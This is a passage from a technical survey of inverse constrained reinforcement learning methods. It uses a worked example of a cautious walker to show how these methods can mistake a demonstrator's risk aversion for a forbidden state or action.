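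### Tests with a simulated grid and 16 volunteers

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid in which simulated demonstrators travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short routes. With 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Since that move leads away from the goal, demonstrators would rarely make it even if allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is weak evidence of a ban.

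They then varied the stopping threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 draws of the data for each setting. The learner inferred more false constraints at lower thresholds and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted paths matched the recorded ones closely even though many of the constraints were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the learner has found the real constraints.

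The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, which was divided into one-foot squares. The nominal reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor. It missed some blocked squares, but forbidding the ones it marked already made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three clear squares by mistake. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might also have marked more clear squares.

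The learner in this test had two advantages that the learner watching the walker on the slope lacks. The recordings without the obstacle had already fixed the cost function for walking, so the learner didn't have to guess it. The volunteers could also see exactly where each step would take them, so their attitudes to risk hardly mattered.

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movements by dividing them into cells. For a simulated pendulum, it used 100 equal-sized candidate regions, formed from ten ranges of angle and ten ranges of speed. Candidates of different sizes are hard to compare, since a larger region can "explain away" more odd behaviour simply because more paths go through it. The method also checks which regions the pendulum passes through between cells, so that it cannot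 jump over a forbidden one.

One use they propose is to infer limits on joint movement in people whose back pain has no identifiable cause. A patient may be unable to reach a posture, or may avoid it because it hurts one time in twenty. Their model treats movements as deterministic and cannot represent this caution, so it could mistake the avoided posture for a physical limit.

### From forbidden states to limits on risk

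In a stochastic environment, a demonstrator can end up in a forbidden state through bad luck. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that whoever collected the demonstrations threw out the runs where this happened, and adjusting the predicted frequencies to match. For the walker, a ban on the ditch would remove 5% of ledge crossings from the record without changing what the walker does. The share of detours would rise only from the causal model's prediction of 11.9% to 12.5%. Filtering can therefore explain why the recordings show no falls, but not why they show no ledge crossings.

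McPherson and colleagues instead assume that demonstrators take the risk into account when choosing actions. Their model uses chance constraints, with a separate threshold $\psi(x)$ for each bad state $x$; forbidden actions need no threshold. A threshold of 0 forbids any chance of reaching the state, and a threshold of 1 has no effect.

A constraint $C$ now consists of the thresholds and a list of forbidden actions. Let $\Phi_C(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$, and 0 if it isn't. The soft Bellman recursion works as before but counts only the permitted actions:

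$$V_C(s)=\log\sum_a\Phi_C(s,a)\,e^{Q_C(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the learner has already accepted a set of constraints $C^0$, which may be empty, and is considering a stricter set $C^+$. The key quantity is the ratio

$$F_{C^+}(s)=\frac{e^{V_{C^+}(s)}}{e^{V_{C^0}(s)}}.$$

$F$ plays the same role here as $1-m$ does in the deterministic method. Removing options can't increase the value of a state, so $F$ lies between 0 and 1. The learner rejects candidates that rule out any of the demonstrator's recorded choices. Among the rest, the one with the smallest $F$ at the starting state increases the likelihood most, by a factor of $1/F$ per demonstration.

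The learner can calculate $F$ by working backwards. At the end of the task there are no choices left to restrict, so $F=1$. Now suppose it already knows $F_{t+1}$ for every state the demonstrator could reach next. The candidate changes the value of each next state $s'$ by $\log F_{t+1}(s')$, so it changes the score of an action by the average of those amounts:

$$Q_{C^+}(s,a)=Q_{C^0}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log F_{t+1}(s').$$

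Putting this into the formula for $V_{C^+}$ and dividing by $e^{V_{C^0}(s)}$ gives

$$F_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_{C^0}(a\mid s)\,\Phi_{C^+}(s,a)\exp\left(\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log F_{t+1}(s')\right).$$

The first two factors add up the probabilities of the actions the candidate permits. The exponential reduces the contribution of any permitted action that is likely to lead to places where the candidate forbids attractive options.

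In a deterministic environment, each action has one possible next state, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and $F$ is the probability that a demonstrator without the new rule would happen to obey it. In a stochastic environment, the formula takes a geometric average over the possible next states. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state with $F=1$ and one with $F=0.01$, the geometric average is 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.505. The lower value reflects the fact that a demonstrator who knows about the rule will avoid an action that might lead to such a restrictive state.

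The algorithm calculates these ratios in the same backward pass as the values, so computation grows with the size of the environment at the same rate as in the deterministic method. However, in tasks with several steps, $1/F$ describes a constraint's effect on the likelihood only on average. The exact factor for the choices in a single recording also depends on which states occurred by chance, and its deviations from $1/F$ average out to zero on a logarithmic scale. In the ledge example, where there is only one choice, $1/F$ is exact.

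### The strictest limit that fits the recordings

The learner still needs a value for each threshold. Lowering $\psi(x)$ can remove permitted actions but never add any, so it can only reduce $F$ or leave it unchanged. McPherson and colleagues therefore set each threshold as low as the demonstrations allow. If a demonstrator once chose an action with a 3% chance of leading to $x$, the threshold for $x$ can't be below 3%. This applies even if the demonstrator never ended up in $x$, because the rule uses the known transition probabilities, not the recorded outcomes.

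They also make sure that the threshold never leaves a demonstrator without a permitted action. For each state from which $x$ is reachable in one step, they find the action with the lowest chance of reaching it. The highest of these minimum risks, $\Psi(x)$, is a lower bound on the threshold. The complete rule is

$$\psi(x)=\max\left\{\max_{(s,a)\text{ in the demonstrations}}p(x\mid s,a),\ \Psi(x)\right\}.$$

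Without the lower bound, some states could have no permitted actions and therefore $F=0$. The backward recursion would then assign zero to every earlier action with any chance of leading to such a state.

This rule returns the greatest risk the demonstrator is known to have taken, or the lower bound if that is higher. The demonstrator may have been willing to take more. If someone accepts a 3% risk and the next riskier option carries 20%, every threshold from 3% up to just below 20% permits the same actions and gives the same likelihood, so the tie-breaking rule selects 3%. The estimate also depends on a single extreme observation, so one careless choice in a thousand can raise it permanently.

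McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid. The demonstrators tried to minimise the distance to a goal and could move in eight directions, but each move had a 0.1 chance of going in one of the other seven directions at random. The true constraints were a set of forbidden states, each with a threshold of 0.25.

The first three constraints the algorithm added greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was also a true constraint, but the sixth was false. The algorithm placed it right at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, although there were still true constraints left to find outside that area.

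An algorithm can mistake a chance gap in the demonstrations for a prohibition, especially at the edge of the visited area. Demonstrators would rarely go to distant states anyway, so forbidding those states barely changes the probability of the recordings. The model predicts a few visits to states at the edge, but some of these states are missed by chance. For example, if an unconstrained demonstrator would enter a certain state in 2% of runs, there is about a 13% chance that 100 runs will all miss it. Banning that state would then make the recordings about 7.5 times as likely, even though the gap is a coincidence. An algorithm that compares many such states will probably find a few of these gaps.

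The experiment is a weaker test of the algorithm's ability to measure tolerance for risk. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.25 for both the candidate and the true constraints, so the algorithm had to find only their locations. The results couldn't have revealed the exact threshold anyway, because a move has a 0.9 chance of reaching the intended neighbouring state and about a 0.014 chance of reaching each of the others. Any threshold from about 0.014 to just below 0.9 forbids deliberately entering a bad state but permits the risk of slipping into it, so a demonstrator with a tolerance of 2% would behave exactly like one with a tolerance of 80%.

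### A false ban on the ledge

Now suppose there is no rule on the slope, and the walker ranks paths by the CVaR of their cost over the worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR is 22 for the ledge and 6 for the detour, so the walker always takes the detour. The learner knows the costs and the 5% chance of a fall, and uses the method of McPherson and colleagues.

Without a constraint, the causal model scores the paths by expected cost, 4 and 6, and predicts a detour with probability 0.119. A ban on the ledge leaves only the detour. The task ends after that one choice, so the exponential in the recursion equals 1, and

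$$F=0.881\times 0+0.119\times 1=0.119.$$

Each detour is therefore about 8.4 times ($1/0.119$) as likely with a ban as without one. After ten detours, the factor is about 1.7 billion. The ban also reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 2.13, far above the threshold of 0.1, so Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule would accept it after one detour.

The learner can also consider a constraint on the ditch. The detour has no chance of leading there, so the greatest risk in the recordings is zero. The lower bound $\Psi$ is zero too, because the walker always has the detour as a safe alternative. The inferred tolerance for falling is therefore zero, which rules out the ledge and gives the same $F$ as a direct ban:

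| Rule under consideration | Ledge permitted | $F$ | Factor per detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Ban on the ledge | no | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| No chance of the ditch allowed | no | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| At most a 1% chance of the ditch | no | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| At most a 5% chance of the ditch | yes | 1 | 1 |

The ban on the ledge and the zero tolerance for the ditch have exactly the same score, and seeing more detours won't change that. Once the learner has accepted one, the other removes no further probability, so the greedy procedure won't add it. Which one the learner accepts may depend on the order in which the program lists its candidates.

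Both are wrong about this walker, who would accept the same 5% chance of falling if a fall added a penalty of less than 8 units. The average over the worst tenth of ledge crossings would then be below 6. The threshold is zero only because the walker's usual path is completely safe.

The error comes from the assumption that the demonstrator ranks options by expected cost. Changing only that assumption confirms this. If the learner puts the CVaR scores of 22 and 6 into the same choice rule, it predicts a detour with probability 0.9999999 even without a ban. $F$ is then almost exactly 1, and ten detours provide essentially no evidence for a ban. The greedy search and the backward recursion work correctly in both cases. In the original calculation, they find the best of the candidate explanations, but the candidates don't include a cautious walker.

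More recordings make the error worse, because each one multiplies the odds in favour of a ban by 8.4. A year of daily detours would multiply them by about $10^{337}$. This factor measures how badly the model without a ban predicts the walker's choices, but it doesn't show that the ban is real.

The assumed amount of noise can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the walker is risk-neutral, a fall costs 100 extra units, and the learner knows both facts. The detour is now the better path on average, but the noisy model still gives the ledge a 27% probability on each crossing. Ten detours in a row still favour a ban by a factor of about 23, because the walker is more consistent than the assumed noise level implies.

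McPherson and colleagues recognise the limitation. They suggest that risk-sensitive models or prospect theory might describe human experts, and they want future algorithms to withstand such biases or make use of them. They also hope that their method will help researchers study how experts plan around risk. The ledge example suggests that researchers should be cautious about using the inferred thresholds for this, since a threshold reflects which risks the demonstrator took, but not how bad the outcomes were or what the demonstrator gained by taking those risks.

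It is still common to assume that the expert maximises expected reward under a hard constraint. Zhang and colleagues do so in their 2026 method, which represents constraints with neural networks. Their program generates variations on the demonstrations that would earn a higher reward, and uses them as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour. Their experts face no uncertainty about where an action leads, so caution about chance outcomes can't mislead the method there. Applying the same idea to the slope using expected costs would make a ledge crossing one of the forbidden examples.

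### Bayesian constraint inference

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method that calculates a posterior distribution, the probability of each possible set of constraints given the demonstrations, instead of choosing a single best constraint. The method can use incomplete recordings and even unconnected pairs of states and actions. The posterior also shows where the learner is uncertain, so the learner can ask for demonstrations that would reduce the uncertainty.

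In the method Liu and colleagues describe, the program repeatedly proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then uses causal entropy to calculate how likely the demonstrations would be under that proposal. Proposals that fit the demonstrations well appear more often in the final sample. The method is mainly for environments with discrete states, because sampling sets of constraints from a continuous space takes too much computation.

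In the walker example, a posterior would show that the two rules are tied. Suppose the learner gives equal prior probability to no rule, a ban on the ledge, and zero tolerance for the ditch. After ten detours, each of the two rules has a probability of almost exactly one half, and the probability of no rule is about 3 in 10 billion. The learner is almost certain that a rule applies but undecided about which one. If it had also considered a CVaR walker with no rule, that explanation would have ended up with about a third of the probability, as would each of the two rules.

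Inferring a penalty allows for a walker who dreads the ditch. If the penalty applies to each fall, adding 100 units to the known 40 gives ten detours in a row a probability of 0.62, and adding 200 gives 0.997. Under a ban the probability is 1, so the recordings aren't enough to tell a large penalty from a prohibition. But the calculation still multiplies the penalty by the 5% chance of a fall and ranks paths by their average outcome, so a walker who puts extra weight on the worst outcomes will look like someone who thinks the ditch is much worse than it is.

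In a later paper, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask people to sort recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to indicate how far apart the groups are. This helps a robot learn that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than brushing against a branch. The method still takes the ordinary reward as known, as they note earlier work did, and it compares recordings by the rewards each run actually produced. Someone might rank a successful ledge crossing below a detour because the crossing was reckless. Since the crossing earned more reward than the detour, the method could account for that ranking only by adding a penalty to the ledge itself.

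## Learning constraints with neural networks in noisy environments

Testing candidate constraints one at a time works on a grid with a few hundred states, but a walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the candidates can't be listed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network that scores any combination of state and action, and many later methods do the same.

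They illustrate the problem with two bridges. An agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge because that route is shorter. In the real world, a lion is on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner with the simulator and the expert's recordings can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge. The method represents this as a hard constraint, as it would a rule against using the bridge, even though the lion is a danger and not a rule.

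### Training a policy and a constraint in turn

The network gives each state and action a permission score $g_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. A score near 1 means "permitted". The score of a path $\zeta$ is the product of the scores along it, so one forbidden step is enough to give the whole path a score near zero. The learner then repeats two steps:

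1. It trains a policy in the simulator to earn as much of the known reward as possible, while keeping the expected value of $1-g_\theta(\zeta)$ below a very small budget.
2. It updates the network to raise the scores of the demonstrator's paths relative to those of the policy's paths.

The second step maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the path formula for deterministic environments, with the permission score in place of a yes-or-no test:

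$$P_\theta(\zeta)=\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}g_\theta(\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta}e^{R(\zeta)}g_\theta(\zeta).$$

The average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is therefore

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(\zeta_i)+\log g_\theta(\zeta_i)\right]-\log Z(\theta).$$

The rewards don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. For the last term, the identity $\nabla g=g\,\nabla\log g$ gives

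$$\nabla\log Z(\theta)=\sum_\zeta\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}g_\theta(\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}\nabla\log g_\theta(\zeta).$$

The fraction is the probability that the learner's own policy takes the path, which makes the sum an average over that policy's behaviour. The full gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log g_\theta(\zeta_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log g_\theta(\zeta)\right].$$

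The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the scores of what the learner's policy does. The terms cancel where the two behave alike, so the updates stop once the behaviour matches everywhere.

Anwar and colleagues can estimate both terms from sampled paths, so they need a simulator but no formula for the transition probabilities. They also add a term that favours scores near 1, to encourage the network to forbid as little as possible. Because training a new policy after every update would be slow, they reuse paths from an older policy and reweight them to account for the changed scores.

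Their tests included two simulated robots, one with two legs and one with four, that could move more easily backwards than forwards but had to stay out of a region behind them. The method matched the expert's reward and kept violations low, as did a simpler method that trains a classifier to recognise the expert's behaviour and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward. The two methods differed when the researchers reused the four-legged robot's constraint for other robots. With the simpler method, these robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, which suggests that the method had forbidden far too much.

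### How missing ledge crossings become a constraint

For the walker, the learner has only two scores to learn, one for the ledge and one for the detour. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner's policy takes the ledge. The demonstrator never takes it, so the gradient is $-q$ with respect to the logarithm of the ledge's score and $+q$ with respect to the logarithm of the detour's. If the policy ranks the paths by average cost, 4 for the ledge and 6 for the detour, it starts with $q=0.881$ and the update lowers the ledge's score sharply. When that score has fallen to 0.1, the policy still takes the ledge 42% of the time. At 0.01 it does so 7% of the time, and the gradient has shrunk in proportion.

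The constraint is the only part of the model that can change. The designer has fixed the reward, the simulator fixes the odds of a slip, and the policy ranks options by average reward. Training therefore adds to the constraint whatever the learner would do but the demonstrator doesn't. The updates are the same whether the walker obeys a fence, ranks paths by the worst tenth of their outcomes, or has a fear of the ditch that the reward doesn't include.

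The network could also give a low score to the ditch instead of the ledge. But the policy falls into the ditch on only one in twenty ledge crossings, so the push on the ditch's score is $0.05q$, compared with $q$ for the ledge's. If the network can adjust the two scores separately, the learned constraint will mostly apply to the ledge, even when the ditch is the only reason to avoid the ledge.

Noise causes a further difficulty because, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, their likelihood holds only for deterministic environments. This likelihood is the same path formula that treats good luck as the demonstrator's choice. Researchers have tried several ways of replacing it.

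### Causal entropy with learned costs

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, bring causal entropy to continuous environments. McPherson and colleagues had already used it for constraint inference, but their algorithm has to go through every state. The new method looks for a policy that maximises the known reward plus a bonus for causal entropy, while its average features match those of the demonstrations. Each feature $f_k$ gets a multiplier $\lambda_k$, and the soft Bellman recursion becomes

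$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda^{\top}f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The term $\lambda^{\top}f(s,a)$ is the learned cost. After each round of policy training, the learner updates the multipliers with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[f_k]\right)\right\}.$$

The penalty on a feature increases when the policy exhibits it more than the demonstrator does. In practice, the features come from a neural network that the learner trains along with the multipliers.

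This corrects the treatment of luck but keeps the logic of the 2021 method. Baert and colleagues state that behaviour that would earn a high reward but is missing from the demonstrations is a potential constraint, because some principle probably keeps the expert from it. On the slope, the cost of the ledge rises until the policy stops crossing there. They set the temperature at 0.0001 in most of their experiments, which makes the policy almost perfectly consistent. At that temperature, an extra cost of 2.001 would reduce ledge crossings to about one in 22,000. The learned cost would therefore settle just above the difference between the two paths' average costs, which is 2. That number reflects what the walker gave up by taking the detour, and it would be the same whether the ledge was banned or the walker mildly disliked it.

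The causal method does handle noisy environments better. In one test, an agent crossed a grid where each action had some probability of being replaced by a move to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability rose, the causal method's reward fell a little and its constraint violations increased slightly. Two methods that use ordinary entropy worked with small amounts of randomness but failed with larger amounts. A fourth method, which generates alternative paths and solves for constraints that exclude them, recovered the true constraints perfectly without noise but became unreliable with it.

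The experts in these tests were programs that Baert and colleagues had trained to maximise expected reward under the true constraints. The environment was noisy, but the experts had no aversion to risk beyond what the constraints required, so the tests couldn't show whether the method infers false constraints from cautious behaviour. The researchers warn that the method assumes nearly optimal demonstrations and may assign costs to harmless regions when that assumption fails. A cautious expert would break the assumption, because its behaviour is suboptimal when measured by average reward.

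### Budgets for average cost

Matching the demonstrator's behaviour exactly leaves little room for accidents. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* instead learns a cost function $c$ whose expected total must stay within a budget $\epsilon$. Write $J^\pi(c)$ for the expected total under policy $\pi$. The policy step finds the best policy with $J^\pi(c)\le\epsilon$ and adds it to a growing set $\Pi$. The constraint step then solves

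$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}J^\pi(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\text{demo}}(c)\le\epsilon.$$

The procedure raises the constraint cost of the lowest-cost policy found so far as much as possible while keeping the demonstrator within the cost limit. Eventually, every policy except the demonstrator's becomes infeasible. The paper proves that this procedure converges to the demonstrator's behaviour, provided that no other policy earns the same reward. The practical version replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of past policies and loses this guarantee.

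On the slope, the first policy takes the ledge, so the next update raises the ledge's cost, which the network keeps between 0 and 1. Suppose the ledge ends up with a cost of 1, the detour with 0, and the budget is 0.01. The best policy within that budget still takes the ledge once in a hundred crossings, saving 0.02 units on average. The learned rule reproduces the recordings almost exactly, and would do so whatever the walker's reason for avoiding the ledge.

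The paper's hypothesis is that if demonstrators aren't optimal, the method would find alternative constraints under which their behaviour becomes optimal. This happens with a cautious walker. Noise in the demonstrations has a less predictable effect. In tests on slippery grids, a little noise improved the learned constraint, but a lot made learning harder.

### Applying CVaR to the safety cost

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner needs some aversion to risk because human experts often have it. An imitator that cares only about averages, they say, can't accurately reproduce what a cautious expert does. They keep the expected reward as the objective but put CVaR on the safety cost:

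$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]+\text{entropy bonus}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{CVaR}_\alpha\left(\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right)\le\epsilon.$$

CVaR depends on the whole distribution of future costs, so the learner needs more than an estimate of the average. It uses a network that represents the distribution by 64 quantiles. It trains the network so that the distribution of the remaining cost from a state matches that of the immediate cost plus the discounted remaining cost from the next state. The distributions at earlier states then include bad outcomes that have a small probability.

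The method also addresses a shortage of data. A constraint network has to score places that no recording covers, and its scores there may be inaccurate. Xu and Liu train a second pair of networks to generate artificial paths, some resembling the expert's and some the learner's, and add these to the training data. In their grid experiments, this removed some of the false constraints that the 2021 method inferred.

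A learner that is less cautious than the demonstrator can mistake the demonstrator's safety margin for part of the constraint. Suppose a demonstrator in a windy place always walks two cells away from a pit. A less cautious learner would walk along the edge, so each update would lower the score of the cells in between, and the learned pit would be wider than the real one. A learner that keeps its own margin doesn't use those cells, so its updates don't lower their scores. Xu and Liu show the difference in behaviour on a grid where both learners know the true constraints. At one critical cell, a standard learner moves left, close to a forbidden cell, while theirs moves diagonally up and left, keeping a larger distance.

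However, the method applies CVaR only to the safety cost $c$, so it allows for caution about breaking a rule but not about the task itself. The 40 units of time and effort that the walker loses in a fall are part of the task's reward, which the method still averages. If the walker has no rule to obey and ranks paths by CVaR over the worst tenth of total cost, a learner with $c$ at zero still prefers the ledge. The network therefore raises $c$ until the learner stops crossing, which produces a false constraint, as in the earlier methods.

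### Results in noisy grids and simulated robots

Xu and Liu tested the method on three 7-by-7 grids. The agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden cells, and the environment occasionally replaced its action with a random one. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the constraint.

| Grid | Random actions | CVaR method | 2021 method | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
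| 1 | 1% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The improvement is large and consistent, but random actions can explain only part of it. At the lower noise level, a run of 20 steps has about a 2% chance of containing any random action, yet the 2021 method broke the constraint in 36% of runs on the first grid. Nearly all of those violations must have other causes, such as errors in the learned constraint or a poorly trained policy. The artificial paths may therefore contribute as much to the improvement as CVaR. In tests with simulated robots, versions with only one of these two additions also generally beat the baselines.

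With strong noise, the method broke the constraint in 7% of runs with a two-legged robot, against 67% for the 2021 method, and earned about five times the reward. With a four-legged robot, its violation rate was 42%, higher than that of three of the four baselines. The method that adds a classifier's output to the reward had the lowest rate, 29%, but earned less than a third as much reward. The violation rates varied a good deal between the four training runs. On the second grid with 1% random actions, a simple classifier earned slightly more reward than the CVaR method, 0.716 against 0.683, but broke the constraint twice as often.

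Another experiment isolated the effect of CVaR by giving every learner the true constraints. Learners that used the average over the worst quarter of costs usually committed fewer violations than learners that used the plain average, but sometimes became so cautious that they collected less reward. An overcautious learner also distorts inference in the opposite direction from a careless one. If it already avoids a forbidden cell out of caution, the recordings provide it with no evidence that the cell is forbidden.

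These experiments don't directly test the claim about cautious human experts. The appendix lists the number of expert recordings for each robot task, 10 for one robot and 50 for each of the others, but not how the experts learned or whether they were averse to risk. The results measure how safely the learner behaves. A low violation rate is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't establish that the method has correctly separated the demonstrator's caution from the demonstrator's rules.

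### The designer chooses the risk level and the budget

The demonstrations determine the cost function only after a designer has chosen $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. On the slope, suppose the network can attach a safety cost $\kappa$ to a fall and to nothing else. The budget is 0.01, and the walker picks one path and sticks to it. The cost that the learner needs in order to exclude the ledge depends on the risk measure:

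| Chosen risk measure | Safety cost of the ledge | Rules out the ledge when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $0.05\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is above 0.20 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | $0.2\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is above 0.05 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $0.5\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is above 0.02 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is above 0.01 |

The values in every row reproduce the detours. If the designer assumes too little risk aversion, the learner can compensate with a higher penalty for falling, and the fit to the recordings won't reveal the error. Someone who read $\kappa$ as a measure of how much the walker minds falling could get answers that differ by a factor of 20.

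*Learning Soft Constraints* argues that fixing the budget in advance loses no generality, since multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. The argument also works for CVaR, which doubles when all costs double. But it requires a cost function that can take any value, and a network's outputs can't be scaled up indefinitely if they are limited to between 0 and 1.

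The risk level has no such equivalence. Suppose a fall from a second path is as bad as a fall from the ledge but happens half the time. By average cost, the second path is ten times as bad as the ledge, but by CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, it is only twice as bad. Rescaling can't turn one set of values into the other, so a wrong risk level gives the learned cost the wrong shape as well as the wrong scale.

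Xu and Liu's experiments used a risk level of 0.25 for two robots and 0.95 for the other three. By their formula, a level of 0.95 averages over the worst 95% of outcomes, which is almost the plain average. They also set the budget at one hundred-millionth, because noise makes it hard to avoid violations altogether. With a budget this small, the choice between the average and CVaR hardly changes which policies are acceptable, since either way a policy must almost never incur a cost. When costs are never negative, CVaR lies between the average and the average divided by the risk level $\alpha$, so at a level of 0.25 the two differ by at most a factor of four. CVaR probably has more influence on how the learner trades safety against reward during training, especially when no policy can meet the budget.

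*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes confidence-aware versions of ICRL, which aim for constraints that are at least as strict as the real ones with a probability the designer chooses. This protects against having too few recordings, but not against a wrong theory of the demonstrator. If the walker has no rule to obey, a learned ban on the ledge is stricter than the real constraints, so it meets this target even though it is wrong.

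### Penalising unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid some of these choices by not inferring a constraint at all. Their method trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs among those the demonstrators visited. The learner then receives a mixture of the task's reward and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\left(1-\phi(s)\right)\log\phi(s).$$

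If the classifier gives a state a probability $\phi(s)$ of 0.5 of being familiar, the learner gets half the usual reward, minus 0.35. If $\phi(s)$ is 0.1, it gets a tenth of the usual reward, minus 2.07. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrated action in the most similar familiar state. An agent that strays into unfamiliar states has an incentive to return, because it can still earn reward in familiar ones.

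The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, using a keyboard to control the robot. None of the demonstrations incurred a safety cost. In a navigation task, the new method reduced the average safety cost to 34, compared with 49 for an agent trained without regard to safety. The 2021 method had a cost of 63 with one group of settings and 43 with another, but it earned no net reward with the second group. In a task where the robot had to stay within boundaries, a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints had a cost of 5, compared with 29 for the new method, and earned nearly the same reward. In two tasks with a simulated car, the new method had fewer violations than the 2021 method but earned a slightly negative reward.

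These results show that current methods are far from human performance, even in simulation. The human recordings are also as ambiguous as the walker's. In the navigation task, people earned a reward of 11, while the agent that ignored safety earned 27. Some of the difference must come from obeying the rules, but some may come from caution or the difficulty of steering with a keyboard. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method doesn't need to separate these causes because it treats every unfamiliar state as suspect, so on the slope it would stay off the ledge without distinguishing a prohibition from a risk.

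### When a better alternative is wrongly labelled as forbidden

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from behaviour missing from the demonstrations. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, needs no simulator and no recordings of unsafe behaviour. It first uses only the demonstrations to fit a model of how the robot moves. It then randomly changes the controls in short stretches of the demonstrations and uses the model to predict where each altered stretch would lead.

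The method compares the alternatives with the original over $H$ steps. A short gain can lead to a bad position, so the comparison includes an estimate $\hat V$ of the reward still to come from the last state:

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H).$$

If an alternative has a higher $\hat J$ than the demonstrated controls, the method labels it as forbidden and trains a constraint network to reproduce that label. A second part of the training uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. If moving such a solution further in some direction would still increase the reward, a constraint must be preventing that move.

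Zhang and colleagues justify the labels with a short proof. Suppose an alternative earned more than the demonstration without breaking a constraint. The expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and done better than on the path actually taken. This contradicts the assumption that the expert's path was the best permitted one, so the alternative must break a constraint somewhere. The proof assumes that the expert is globally optimal and that movement is deterministic. The researchers describe these as sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly in practice.

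The labels worked well in their tests. On four mazes, the average overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, as a share of their combined area, was 0.71. An earlier method called ICSDICE, which also learns from fixed recordings, scored 0.43 even though it also had recordings that could include violations. In five robot tasks, Counterfactual KKT produced 35% to 97% fewer violating steps than ICSDICE. The method still depends on a model that is accurate away from the demonstrations.

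The proof reaches its contradiction only if the expert and the learner rank paths by the same quantity. A cautious demonstrator in a noisy environment would break this premise. An expert who minimises CVaR can turn down a permitted path that is better on average, and a learner that ranks paths by their average would then label that path as forbidden. This is an inference from the proof's assumptions, not an experimental finding.

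In the walker example, the ledge has the lower average cost unless a fall adds more than 80 units, but a walker who ranks paths by the worst tenth of their outcomes rejects it once a fall adds more than 8. Between 8 and 80, the walker avoids the ledge even though it is permitted, and a learner using averages would label it forbidden. Above 80, the detour is better by both measures, so the learner applies no label. The false labels therefore come from moderately bad accidents rather than the most catastrophic ones.

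Fitting a deterministic model to a noisy environment could widen this range. Zhang and colleagues fit their model by minimising squared error, which leads it to predict the average next state. If the demonstrations never include a slip, the model may not predict one. The ledge would then appear to cost 2 every time and look better than the detour, however bad a fall was.

Small random changes to the controls would rarely turn a detour into a ledge crossing, so the method might never generate one. It would more easily generate a path slightly closer to a wall than a cautious driver's. If that path is permitted and faster on average, the method wrongly labels it prohibited and learns a wall that extends to the edge of the driver's safety margin.

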